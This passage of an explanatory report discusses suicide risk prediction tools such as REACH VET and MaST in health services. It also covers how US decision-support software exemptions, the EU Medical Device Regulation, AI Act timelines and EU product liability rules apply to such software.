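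The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. REACH VET adds a review and a phone call for a few patients and takes nothing away from the others, whereas NICE is mainly worried about services that use a score to ration care. The evidence supports NICE's position on rationing more strongly than its broader ban on prediction. The possible fall in suicide attempts under REACH VET is a reason to test such programmes in England rather than rule them out. English services already use other kinds of risk score. *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)* (Patel, Oram and colleagues, 2022) describes one, developed with six NHS trusts, that identifies the patients most likely to need psychiatric admission or home treatment.

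### Device and AI rules in December 2026

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, not a patient, and may not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the Act itself sets these conditions.

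A tool that shows the doctor the sentence "took 40 tablets, wanted to die" could meet the last condition fairly easily. A risk score calculated from hundreds of variables may not, particularly in an emergency department where nobody has time to examine it. Software that only counts cases for research has no role in a patient's care, so it would not normally be classed as a device.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease in individual patients. If the software informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The requirements are strictest where a wrong decision could cause death, and a maker of suicide risk software would find it hard to rule out that possibility. Hospitals can build devices for their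 own use under separate conditions.

The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk. It also requires risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally set to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. They do not yet apply on either timetable. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients separately. The duties for those systems were originally set to start in August 2026, and the same proposal would delay them to December 2027. An emergency department with such a system needs to check which date is in force.

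New EU product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026 and expressly treat software as a product. A patient harmed by defective software sold after that date can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm, which could be difficult when a clinician read the score and made the final decision.
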